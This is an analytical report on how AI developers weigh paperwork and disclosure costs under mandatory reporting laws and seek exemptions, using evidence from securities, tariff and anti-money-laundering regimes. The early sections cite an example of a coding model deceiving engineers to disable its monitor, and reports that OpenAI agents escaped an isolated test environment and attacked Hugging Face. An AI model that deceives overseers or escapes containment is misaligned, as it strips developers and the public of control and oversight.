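# Regulatory burden and exemption-seeking under mandatory AI reporting rules

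## What AI reporting rules require and how exemptions from them work

Mandatory AI reporting rules are laws that require companies developing artificial intelligence to give a public authority specified information, such as how much computing power they use for training, what their models can do, or what has gone wrong with them. The European Union has required such reports from developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The rules are meant to give governments information they lack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Evidence from the companies makes that choice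 easier. But reporting burdens companies, and they can seek exemptions, which lawfully release them from all or part of the duty.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires companies to report certain AI incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). For example, if a company learns that a model its engineers use for coding has deceived them to disable the software that monitors it, and the episode points to a real risk of catastrophe, the company has 15 days to notify the office. It files through a confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report could fit on one page. According to the statute's text on the legal database CounselStack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and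 plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model.

### The parts of a reporting duty

This duty has seven parts, which recur in every other duty. One part, coverage, determines who must report. In California, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in its summary of the frontier laws that companies with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter requirements. For instance, these "large" developers must send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Thresholds are numbers that determine who or what a duty covers,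 such as 10^26 FLOP or $500 million.

A reporting trigger is the event or condition that makes a report due, such as a calendar date, a training run of a given size, or an incident. California's incident trigger is narrow. Most qualifying incidents involve a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that materializes, which means harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026)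 cites a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU AI Act, which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses (events that could have caused reportable harm but did not) or provides a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

The work involved in a report depends on what it must contain and when it is due. California requires a short statement within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, the deadline is 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The developer must also analyse root causes, describe the chain of events and list corrective measures, then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

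AI reports go to an emergency-management office in California, the financial regulator in New York, and a specialised AI Office in Brussels for the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that reports on AI in their twenty jurisdictions mostly go through channels that governments built for older regimes, as in California and New York. This avoids setting up a new agency, but the officials who receive the reports may have little background in AI.

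Confidentiality rules determine who else may read an incident report. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, according to the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and the public learns of them through an anonymised annual summary to the governor and legislature. California's penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general pursues in court; private citizens cannot sue. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), all frontier developers must report incidents, but the fine applies only to large ones. A smaller developer therefore does not face this fine for failing to report.

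The information itself comes in three kinds, and an authority may want any or all of them:

- **Compute.** A company states the size of a training run. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies notify it of runs above 10^26 FLOP.
- **Capabilities and test results.** A company describes what a model can do and how it checked for danger. Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office such a report before they put a model on the European market.
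- **Incidents.** A company describes something that has already gone wrong, as in the California example.

### Paperwork cost and disclosure cost

A company that owes a report faces two costs. The paperwork cost is the staff time, systems and legal work needed to produce the report. The disclosure cost is the loss the company expects from what the report reveals, through liability, new rules, bad publicity or exposed secrets.

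If the Hugging Face attack had qualified as a reportable incident under SB 53, the form would have taken OpenAI little effort beyond the investigation it had to carry out anyway. The consequences of the facts becoming known were much larger. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose tougher rules. These were to include a wider list of reportable incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 16 November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI. Two days later, Newsom published recommendations that would let the state set baseline safety standards and order an emergency shutdown of a model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

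The lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. The state wants an injunction and $2,500 from each defendant per proven violation. No court has yet tested the allegations. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

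This is imperfect evidence that disclosure can harm a company. Hugging Face made the intrusion public itself, so a suit might have come whatever OpenAI did, and the complaint is not based on SB 53. But the count of 80 came from OpenAI's own statements to investigators and now appears in a public court filing. A company deciding how much to tell a regulator is likely to give that more thought than the hours it takes to fill in a form.

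### Forms of relief

Relief from a reporting duty can take two forms, which *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) calls carveouts and dispensations. Carveouts are written into a rule and apply to everyone who meets a condition. Dispensations come later, when officials release a particular person or firm from a duty that still binds everyone else.

Carveouts take several forms. A higher threshold applies the duty to fewer companies or models. A class exemption releases a category of firms, products or activities. Congress granted one in 2018, when it freed smaller community banks from some of the capital requirements it had introduced after the financial crisis. A narrower trigger leaves the company under the duty but shortens the list of events it has to report. A postponement delays the start of the duty. Illinois has put off its requirements for published safety frameworks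 and independent audits until January 2028, a year after the rest of its law takes effect.

Deemed compliance and preemption are two other kinds of relief, and both depend on a second set of rules. Under deemed compliance, a company that meets one regime's requirements counts as meeting another's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard, and a company that follows it meets its California duty. Under preemption, a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, usually when national law displaces state or local law. When California enacted SB 53, Senator Ted Cruz promised to revive his push to stop states from regulating AI (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). Illinois has preempted local rules by barring its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

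All six normally leave a public record, because lawmakers or agencies have to put them in a bill, a regulation or a formal designation, but the meetings where companies argue for them may not.

Relief for a single company is harder to see. A waiver is an exemption that an authority grants to a named firm or product on request. The EU AI Office can exempt an individual model even if its training exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An agency may also extend one company's deadline without changing anyone else's. Non-enforcement means that the duty remains law but the authority chooses not to act on breaches. Sometimes the authority announces this, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did for a range of environmental duties early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It may also promise this to one firm in a "no-action letter", or take no action on a case and leave no written record.

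Redaction is different because the company makes the first decision about what to withhold, delivering the report with parts blacked out. Under the Illinois law, a developer must publish its auditor's report and send it to the state in redacted form, while keeping the full text, which officials may ask to see. Outsiders can see that something is missing but can't tell whether it is a trade secret or just embarrassing.

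Companies can lobby for relief collectively, through trade associations that represent a whole industry. For example, the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, warned that SB 53 could discourage start-ups. A firm can also lobby privately for relief that mainly benefits itself. This appeals to firms because, as Coglianese and colleagues put it, the ideal rule for a firm is often one that binds its competitors and exempts the firm.

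Their main example is a US rule that requires refineries to blend in renewable fuel or buy credits. The investor Carl Icahn owned a company, CVR Energy, that was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on credits. While advising President Trump on regulation, he tried and failed to have the EPA amend the rule. In 2018 the EPA reportedly gave one of his refineries a hardship waiver under a provision that Congress wrote for small refineries, although the refinery was large. Press reports describe the waiver, the failed attempt and the advisory role, but the three scholars are inferring that influence won the waiver. They hedge this claim ("appears to have played a key role"), and the EPA also gave waivers to other companies' refineries.

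Not every company that lobbies on reporting wants less of it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### How common relief is in US federal law

Critics of regulation often measure it by counting. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, for example, count five expressions in federal rules: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". Coglianese and colleagues paired that list with five words that relieve duties: "waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance". They used a computer to count the terms on both lists, including all grammatical variants, in the main sources of federal law. As a check, two legally trained readers looked at 150 randomly chosen words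 in context and found that 95 percent had the expected meaning.

| Source | Relieving words | Imposing words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, the government's daily journal (2016) | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 to 5.1 |
| Code of Federal Regulations, the rules in force (2017) | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 to 5.9 |
| United States Code, the statutes (2019) | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 to 6.5 |

The 1,210 regulations with the largest economic effects issued between 1982 and 2016 contained one obligation-relieving word for every 6.0 that imposed an obligation, and 84 percent contained at least one relieving word. So federal law has about one relieving word for every five to six that impose an obligation.

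In one of the study's cases, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer of private pensions, issued a 2015 final rule whose waivers exempted about 94 percent of pension plans and their sponsors from many of its reporting requirements. The agency reasonably wanted to focus on the plans most likely to fail. Exemptions can improve a reporting system if they remove only reports that nobody needs.

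The ratio is rough because it depends on which words go into each list, and the five used were chosen from nineteen candidates. "Except" supplied about half of the relieving words in the Code of Federal Regulations, and many of those uses must be minor. The count may also be too low. A single clause that allows an official to "waive the provisions of this subpart" can undo hundreds of duties, and an agency can decline to enforce a rule without any text to count. Individual waivers are mostly missing from the count because few agencies have to publish them. Even so, the Federal Register published an average of 567 notices of waivers or exemptions a year between 1979 and 2016. The figures show that powers to grant relief are common throughout federal law, but not how often agencies use them or for whom, and they do not cover state or European law.

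The study's legal argument matters more for reporting rules than its word count. An agency generally has to follow stricter procedures, and faces a more serious prospect of court review, when it imposes a duty than when it lifts one. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with two Supreme Court cases. In 1980 the Court struck down a tighter workplace limit on benzene, a carcinogen, because the regulator had not shown a significant risk. It did not object to the regulator leaving some 800,000 service-station workers out of the rule, which no party had contested. In 2020 the Court upheld exemptions from a duty to cover contraception in health insurance, finding that the statute gave the agency "virtually unbridled discretion" to create them.

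Part of the explanation is that a company facing a new duty can sue and has the money to do it, while the people who lose protection when an agency grants an exemption are scattered, may not know about it, and often have no standing to challenge it in court. The imbalance has limits. Carveouts usually go through more procedure than dispensations, and in 2014 the Supreme Court threw out an EPA carveout for small sources of greenhouse gases because it contradicted the Clean Air Act. In a shorter article, *Unrules Can Unravel Business Regulations*, the three scholars argue that agencies should still grant exemptions, but with greater transparency and under closer oversight.

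## Why a reporting duty gives firms a reason to seek exemptions

Officials can usually lift a reporting duty with less procedure than they need to impose one, so a firm that dislikes the duty has someone to ask. Whether it asks depends on what it expects to gain and what asking will cost. In symbols, a firm seeks relief when

p × (C + D) > L

C is the paperwork cost of the duty and D is the loss from disclosure, both added up over the years the relief would last. The chance that the request succeeds is p. L is the loss from asking, which includes lobbyists' fees, damage to the firm's reputation and the risk of offending a regulator it will deal with for years.

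Suppose a large AI developer expects to spend $5 million on paperwork and to lose $200 million from what its reports reveal. It has a one-in-ten chance of winning an exemption, and the campaign would cost $3 million. The expected gain is a tenth of $205 million, or $20.5 million, so the developer lobbies. If the government halves the paperwork cost, the expected gain falls only to $20.25 million, and the developer still lobbies.

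A small firm with little to reveal might join a shared campaign for an exemption but would not fund one alone. Suppose it spends $2 million on paperwork and expects to lose $500,000 from disclosure. Its expected gain of $250,000 would not cover a $3 million campaign, but it would cover a $200,000 share of one run by a trade association. If the firm's paperwork costs were halved, its expected gain would no longer cover that share, and it would drop out. All the numbers are illustrative.

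| | Large developer | Small firm in an association |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork cost (C) | $5 million | $2 million |
| Disclosure cost (D) | $200 million | $0.5 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of asking (L) | $3 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected gain | $20.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Expected gain with paperwork halved | $20.25 million | $0.15 million |

For the large developer, lobbying stops paying only if D drops below $25 million, p drops below about 1.5 percent, or L rises above $20.5 million. The result depends heavily on D, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. D counts only the losses that relief would prevent, so it excludes losses from news that would emerge anyway, as it did in the Hugging Face case. Asking to stop reporting incidents also invites suspicion, which raises L most for the firms with the largest D.

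### What listed companies do to avoid disclosure rules

Companies have a reason to exaggerate the cost of a rule they want to escape, so economists prefer to study their behavior. The best evidence comes from US stock-market regulation, where many rules apply only above a certain public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) uses the floats that companies stated in their annual reports from 1994 to 2018 to look for crowding just below three thresholds. Companies under $25 million could disclose less. Those under $75 million escaped the most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Section 404, which requires managers to assess the controls that keep the accounts accurate and an outside auditor to check them. From 2012, newly listed companies under $700 million kept a package of lighter duties.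 Companies crowded below all three thresholds while the rules were in force. The paper found no crowding in years without the rules, or around amounts that triggered no rule.

The researchers estimated the cost of the rules from what companies lost by staying small. Companies mostly shrank their float by replacing equity with debt, which left them with more debt than suited them. This costs less than compliance for a company slightly above the line, but more for one far above it. For some company in between, the two cost the same, so its loss from the extra debt equals the cost of complying. At the $75 million line, that company would have had a float of about $95 million without the rules.

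The 2024 published version of Ewens, Xiao and Xu's paper estimates that the rules cost companies near the thresholds 1.2 to 1.8 percent of market value. The total for the median listed company was 4.3 percent, or 2.1 to 6.3 percent depending on the assumptions. The method cannot separate C from D, because its estimates include both the harm from revealing secrets to competitors and the fees to lawyers and accountants, minus any benefit such as cheaper capital. It does suggest that companies overstate their burden. The 2022 version put the cost of Section 404 and faster filing at about $122,000 a year for a company at the $75 million line, while companies with floats of $75 million to $250 million told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Section 404 alone cost them a median of $510,000. The gap is partly because surveys ignore the benefits of compliance, and the higher 2024 estimates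 would narrow it.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied the $75 million line with a difference-in-differences design. Using 6,946 yearly observations from before and after the law, they compared companies that the SEC had temporarily excused from Section 404 with slightly larger ones that had to comply. The law made the excused companies an estimated 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay under the line. These companies also invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, and released more bad news in the quarter before the SEC measures float. Ewens and colleagues, who looked at a narrower band of companies around each line, confirmed the payouts and the bad news but found no cut in investment. Both teams therefore found avoidance but disagree about whether it hurt the real economy.

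The effect may also have faded. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds modest crowding at the same $75 million line from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. It concludes that claims of a large burden are doubtful.

AI developers have a cruder version of this option. A company planning a training run slightly above 10^26 FLOP could trim it to stay under the threshold. A leading developer, whose models are far above the threshold, would have to sell a much weaker product. For that developer, as for some companies in the stock-market studies, shrinking would cost more than complying, so its remaining way to avoid the duty is to persuade someone to raise the threshold or grant an exemption. The $500 million revenue test is harder to avoid. Ewens and colleagues concentrated on public float partly because companies find revenue much harder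 to manipulate.

### Paperwork matters most to small firms

Much of the cost of complying with a disclosure rule is fixed. Ewens and colleagues estimated that a company ten times larger spends only two and a half to three times as much on compliance. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that, among companies that filed internal-control reports in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14 percent of revenue for those worth less than $75 million and 0.13 percent for those worth over $1 billion. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) also found that larger companies pay more, but smaller ones carry the heavier burden.

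Simpler forms should reduce lobbying by small firms much more than lobbying by large ones. Stock-market data come close to testing this. From 2007, companies with a float under $700 million had 15 more days to file their reports. Before 2012 that was the only advantage of staying under the line, and companies did not cluster below it. They began to when staying under it also brought lighter disclosure, an exemption from the auditor's check and delays in adopting new accounting rules. The extra filing time alone was not worth rearranging a company's finances for. However, the later package reduced both paperwork and disclosure, so the episode does not show which of the two attracted companies.

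The gap between C and D is probably wider for AI, because California's short incident report takes far less work than an auditor's review of a large company's accounts. The independent audits Illinois will require from 2028 would raise C, but they would have to be extraordinarily expensive to matter as much as a lawsuit or a new law to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

### Firms with the most to hide

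If p and L are equal across firms, the firm that would have the worst things to report gains the most from not reporting. Anyone who grants waivers on request should therefore expect to lose the most valuable reports first.

The evidence for this is suggestive. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 because no auditor had to check their internal controls, against $719 million in costs from companies that misreported the state of their controls. Some of the exempt companies therefore had problems that an auditor would have exposed. But every company below the size threshold received this exemption, so the figures do not show that the ones with bad controls lobbied for it. Gao and colleagues could not determine whether managers kept their companies small because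 compliance would waste shareholders' money or because better controls would limit managers' ability to benefit themselves, and left that question for later work.

An outsider cannot easily tell whether an AI company seeks relief because of C, the burden of compliance, or D, the harm from disclosing bad news. The company will talk about C, since it can hardly argue in public that it needs protection from its own bad news. A regulator can check a claim about staff hours but cannot easily estimate D, because D depends on facts that only the company knows.

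### Penalties for silence and discounts for honesty

The government controls part of D, because it decides what happens to a firm that reports its own failure. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a lower penalty for those who come forward can benefit both the authority and firms. Suppose the authority catches one violator in five and fines it $50 million, so the expected penalty is $10 million. If the authority accepts $10 million, or slightly less, from anyone who confesses, a violator has no reason to stay quiet. The expected penalty for breaking the rule stays about the same, so the rule still deters violations. The authority saves the expense of finding the firms that confess, and firms that dislike risk face a certain payment instead of an uncertain fine.

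The bargain affects only fines. It doesn't reduce the losses from departing customers, private lawsuits or stricter laws passed in response to the news, which may be most of what an AI developer loses when an incident becomes public. California's fine for failing to report is small beside such losses. Suppose a company would lose $200 million whether it reported an incident or someone else discovered it. On money alone, it would report only if it put the chance of discovery above 99.5 percent, because the fine adds at most $1 million to the loss. If exposure of a cover-up cost another $49 million in lawsuits and lost trust, that threshold would fall to 80 percent. Companies also obey laws for reasons other than money, but the fine by itself gives a developer little reason to report an incident it expects to keep secret.

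Raising the penalty for failing to report also carries a risk. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks report possible money laundering to the government. In the model, the government fines a bank that fails to report a transaction later prosecuted as laundering, but never fines it for reporting an innocent one. The bank sees a warning sign that is informative but unreliable, and its report cannot convey how strong its suspicion is.

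Suppose one transfer in ten is laundering and the bank's signal is right 80 percent of the time. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, 31 percent of those it reports are laundering, compared with about 3 percent of the rest, so investigators know where to look. Now suppose a report costs $1,000 to file and the authorities would detect one in ten unreported cases of laundering. If the bank doesn't report a transfer that looks innocent, it has a 0.27 percent chance of being fined. Once the fine exceeds $370,000, the bank does better to report every transfer. Only one in ten reported transfers is then laundering, the same share as among all transfers, so the reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

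Takáts recommended lower fines, a period free of fines for banks with a good record, and a fee for each report, which would charge banks for some of the harm they do by making other banks' reports less useful. He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because authorities investigate more when the harm is greater, and that already gives banks a stronger incentive to report.

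American data from the period fit the theory. Fines by the Treasury's financial-crime office for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions increased their filings by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These are national totals, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) is a closer test, and its results differ. It compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections and found that the inspections increased reporting, and not only of low-quality reports.

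A bank reports on its customers, so an unnecessary report does it little harm, but an AI developer reports on itself. For a serious incident, D works like a very large version of the fee that Takáts proposed, and the likely failure is that the developer does not report. Over-reporting is more plausible for minor events that embarrass nobody, especially if a law combines heavy fines with a vague trigger. A regulator could then receive many trivial reports and few important ones. Cutting the fines, as Takáts advised for banks, would reduce the trivial reports but might also lead developers to report even fewer serious incidents.

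### When few firms share the gain

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups find it hard to act on a shared interest, because each member enjoys the result whether or not it contributes. Small groups have less of a free-riding problem. If five large developers each expected to gain $20.5 million from a campaign costing $3 million, any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. If a thousand small firms each had $250,000 at stake, none would fund the campaign alone, even though they would gain $250 million in total. Laws that cover only the largest developers thus create opponents, or at least interested parties, who can organise easily.

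Firms that want exemptions will not necessarily lobby for them together. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) models a law with two kinds of benefit. Some go to a whole industry once the law passes, and others go to individual firms, depending on how agencies fill in the parts that Congress left vague. In the model, the largest firms pay for lobbying before the vote because they have the most to gain from the shared benefits, while others wait and compete for the individual ones. The work also cites research finding that firms in less concentrated industries are more likely to lobby through trade associations. A concentrated industry such as frontier AI might therefore have plenty of lobbying, much of it by individual firms.

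To see how much lobbying happens after a vote, You matched lobbying reports filed from 1998 to 2012 with 174 contested laws that began in the House of Representatives between 2001 and 2010. Where the timing was clear, 43.6 percent of the lobbying came after Congress's final vote. When You counted every ambiguous case as lobbying before the vote, the share was still 37.3 percent. The share was much higher for the laws of 2009 and 2010 than for those of 2001 and 2002. Spending was similar before and after the vote, averaging about $51,000 and $43,000 respectively among reports that covered a single issue.

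In 2010, for example, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that left agencies at least 243 rules to write. Two large exchange companies, CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, opposed the bill. After it passed, they fought each other over the details of one rule, which limited the size of trading positions.

The disclosure forms list the law and the issue but not what the lobbyist asked for, so the claim that firms sought private benefits rests on the model and on examples like this one. The evidence on timing is solid and applies directly to AI. A company that lost the argument over SB 53 or the EU AI Act, or took no part in it, can still lobby the officials with the power to grant relief.

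### Tariff exclusions as a test of firm-by-firm relief

Waivers for named firms rarely leave enough data to study, but those from US tariffs on Chinese goods are an exception. From 2018, the US Trade Representative, the president's trade office, let importers request exclusions for individual products. According to *Exclusions for Sale?* (Paris School of Economics, 2024), the exclusions covered $53 billion of imports, or 15.8 percent of those the tariffs targeted, and cost the government $12.6 billion a year in revenue.

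Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 1,022 approved and 5,993 rejected applications, an approval rate of 14.6 percent. They related each outcome to the firm's lobbying and campaign contributions in the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs, so the tariffs could not have prompted the spending. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms) in lobbying raised the chance of approval by 2.15 percentage points. The same increase in contributions to Republicans, who held the presidency, raised it by 3.94 points, while in contributions to Democrats it lowered the chance by 3.40 points. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so both the criteria and politics influenced approval.

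An approval added about $51 million to the market value of the median firm, so an application with an average chance of approval was worth roughly $7.4 million. The 2.15 percentage points that lobbying added to that chance were worth about $1.1 million. The last two figures are probably underestimates, because investors had already priced in some of the approvals they expected.

Researchers disagree about what the lobbying did. Fotak and colleagues interpret the penalty for donating to Democrats as a sign of political favouritism, since a firm's information about its own products is no less useful when the firm supports the other party. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, also found a partisan pattern, with approvals more likely in counties that voted more Republican. But Yan (2025), an economist at Yale, used 50,000 requests to calibrate a model in which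 officials learn from lobbying which tariffs do the most damage. In that model, lobbying cut the total economic loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent, even though the officials were pursuing political aims. Both accounts can be true of the same programme, and a regulator deciding on AI waivers would also get real information from the companies that apply.

Oversight may matter as well. The Commerce Department handled exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs under the oversight of an inspector general, and Fotak and colleagues found no link between contributions and approvals there. However, the two programmes differed in other ways, and the researchers note in a Cato Institute brief that their findings cover a single administration.

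A tariff exclusion costs the government revenue, but officials can still see what the firm imports. An AI developer with a reporting waiver stops supplying the information that officials would need to judge whether the waiver was a mistake. Very few developers would apply, so nobody could find favouritism by comparing approval rates, as Fotak and colleagues did across 7,000 tariff decisions.

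## The 2024 US proposal for reports on compute and model tests

Almost two years before California enacted SB 53, the US federal government set out to collect similar information from AI developers nationwide. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed a rule in September 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS issued a final rule.

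### Who would have reported, and what

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. BIS already ran surveys under the act, but nobody had to respond until BIS issued one, as the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) noted. The proposal would have required reports without BIS having to ask first.

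The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to report if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. Companies would also have had to report plans to do either within six months. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would finish a 10^26-operation training run in just under 12 days, so the cluster reports would have shown BIS which companies had the hardware for such a run. The proposal had no revenue test, and BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

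Biden's order had set the network speed threshold at 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). BIS narrowed this part of the trigger before it received public comments.

Companies would have notified BIS by email every quarter. A company planning a large training run for September, for example, would have had to include it in its 15 April notification. BIS would then have sent questions, and each later step would have had a shorter deadline.

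| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of current and planned activities | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days |
| Resubmit an incomplete filing | 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, or longer if BIS grants an extension |

A company that stopped these activities would still have had to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters. The questions had to cover at least four subjects:

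- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attacks
- who owned and held a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs to run a copy), and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and any fixes the company made
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

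The proposal would have required developers to report test results, but not to run any tests. A developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have had no result to report.

The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A company that failed to notify BIS could face a demand for the information or criminal prosecution, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

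### The estimate of 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that the rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range started at zero because BIS believed that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is about 333 each, or a sixth of a full-time employee's year.

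Three business associations disputed the figure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that a report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model testing, customer forecasting and legal teams. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), also called the estimate too low. None offered its own estimate. The Chamber read 333 hours as the most BIS expected of any company, but the same total divided among only five respondents would be 1,000 hours each.

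The associations may well have been right about the hours, but the cost would still have been small for these companies. At an illustrative $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000. If BIS's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, the cost would be about $670,000, or 0.13 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold California later set. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, agreed with BIS that compliance would cost very little compared with training a large model or running a cluster.

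SIIA also worried about start-ups. Few start-ups could have afforded a 10^26 training run in 2024, though cheaper computing would have brought more companies over the threshold in time. BIS expected to update the thresholds as the technology advanced, and said this might limit the increase in companies covered.

### What the comments asked for

The associations mostly asked BIS to reduce the reporting requirement. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions, and for companies to be allowed to briefly confirm that a model or cluster they had already reported was still running.

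That last request would have saved work with little drawback for the government. Annual reporting would have had a larger drawback. If a company filed each January and listed its plans up to July, BIS would not hear until the following January about a run that the company planned in July and began in August. Two research groups thought that even quarterly reports could miss sudden developments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) proposed extra reports when something unexpected happened, and a schedule based on how long large training runs usually take. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also proposed reports between quarters, and a voluntary channel for employees and outside parties. Hamza Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for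 the Future of Life Institute, recommended broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of chips.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that compute, the proposed trigger for reporting, is a poor measure of risk. Some models that use a great deal of compute are harmless, the think tank said, while some that use less perform better and are more dangerous. It wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance and to raise or lower them as capabilities changed. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, also part of Commerce, had recommended judging risk by capability in its draft guidelines that July.

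The criticism of compute as a threshold is fair, but a performance threshold could not have given BIS the six months' notice it wanted of large runs. A company can estimate a run's compute before the run starts, but it can measure performance only once it has a model to test. A performance threshold would also have depended on tests that companies run themselves, so a company could have delayed its duty to report by testing late or badly. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an interim threshold that BIS would revise.

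Ansari notes that governments using compute thresholds rely on companies' own figures, which they cannot independently verify. Companies may also count compute differently. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and CCIA asked for a list of activities that would not count. Both CCIA and SIIA urged BIS to adopt the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A shared method would make reports easier to compare, but it would let the largest developers help decide what counts towards a threshold that applies to them.

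The Center for Data Innovation also asked BIS to adjust the reporting duty for open-source models, whose many contributors may not know who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. Depending on its terms, the adjustment could have exempted open-source models as a class.

SIIA warned that BIS might collect more data than it could use. But 15 companies filing quarterly would send only 60 notifications a year. The answers to follow-up questions could be long, but BIS would write those questions and could shorten them. The case for fewer reports is therefore much weaker here than in Takáts's model, where banks file too many reports.

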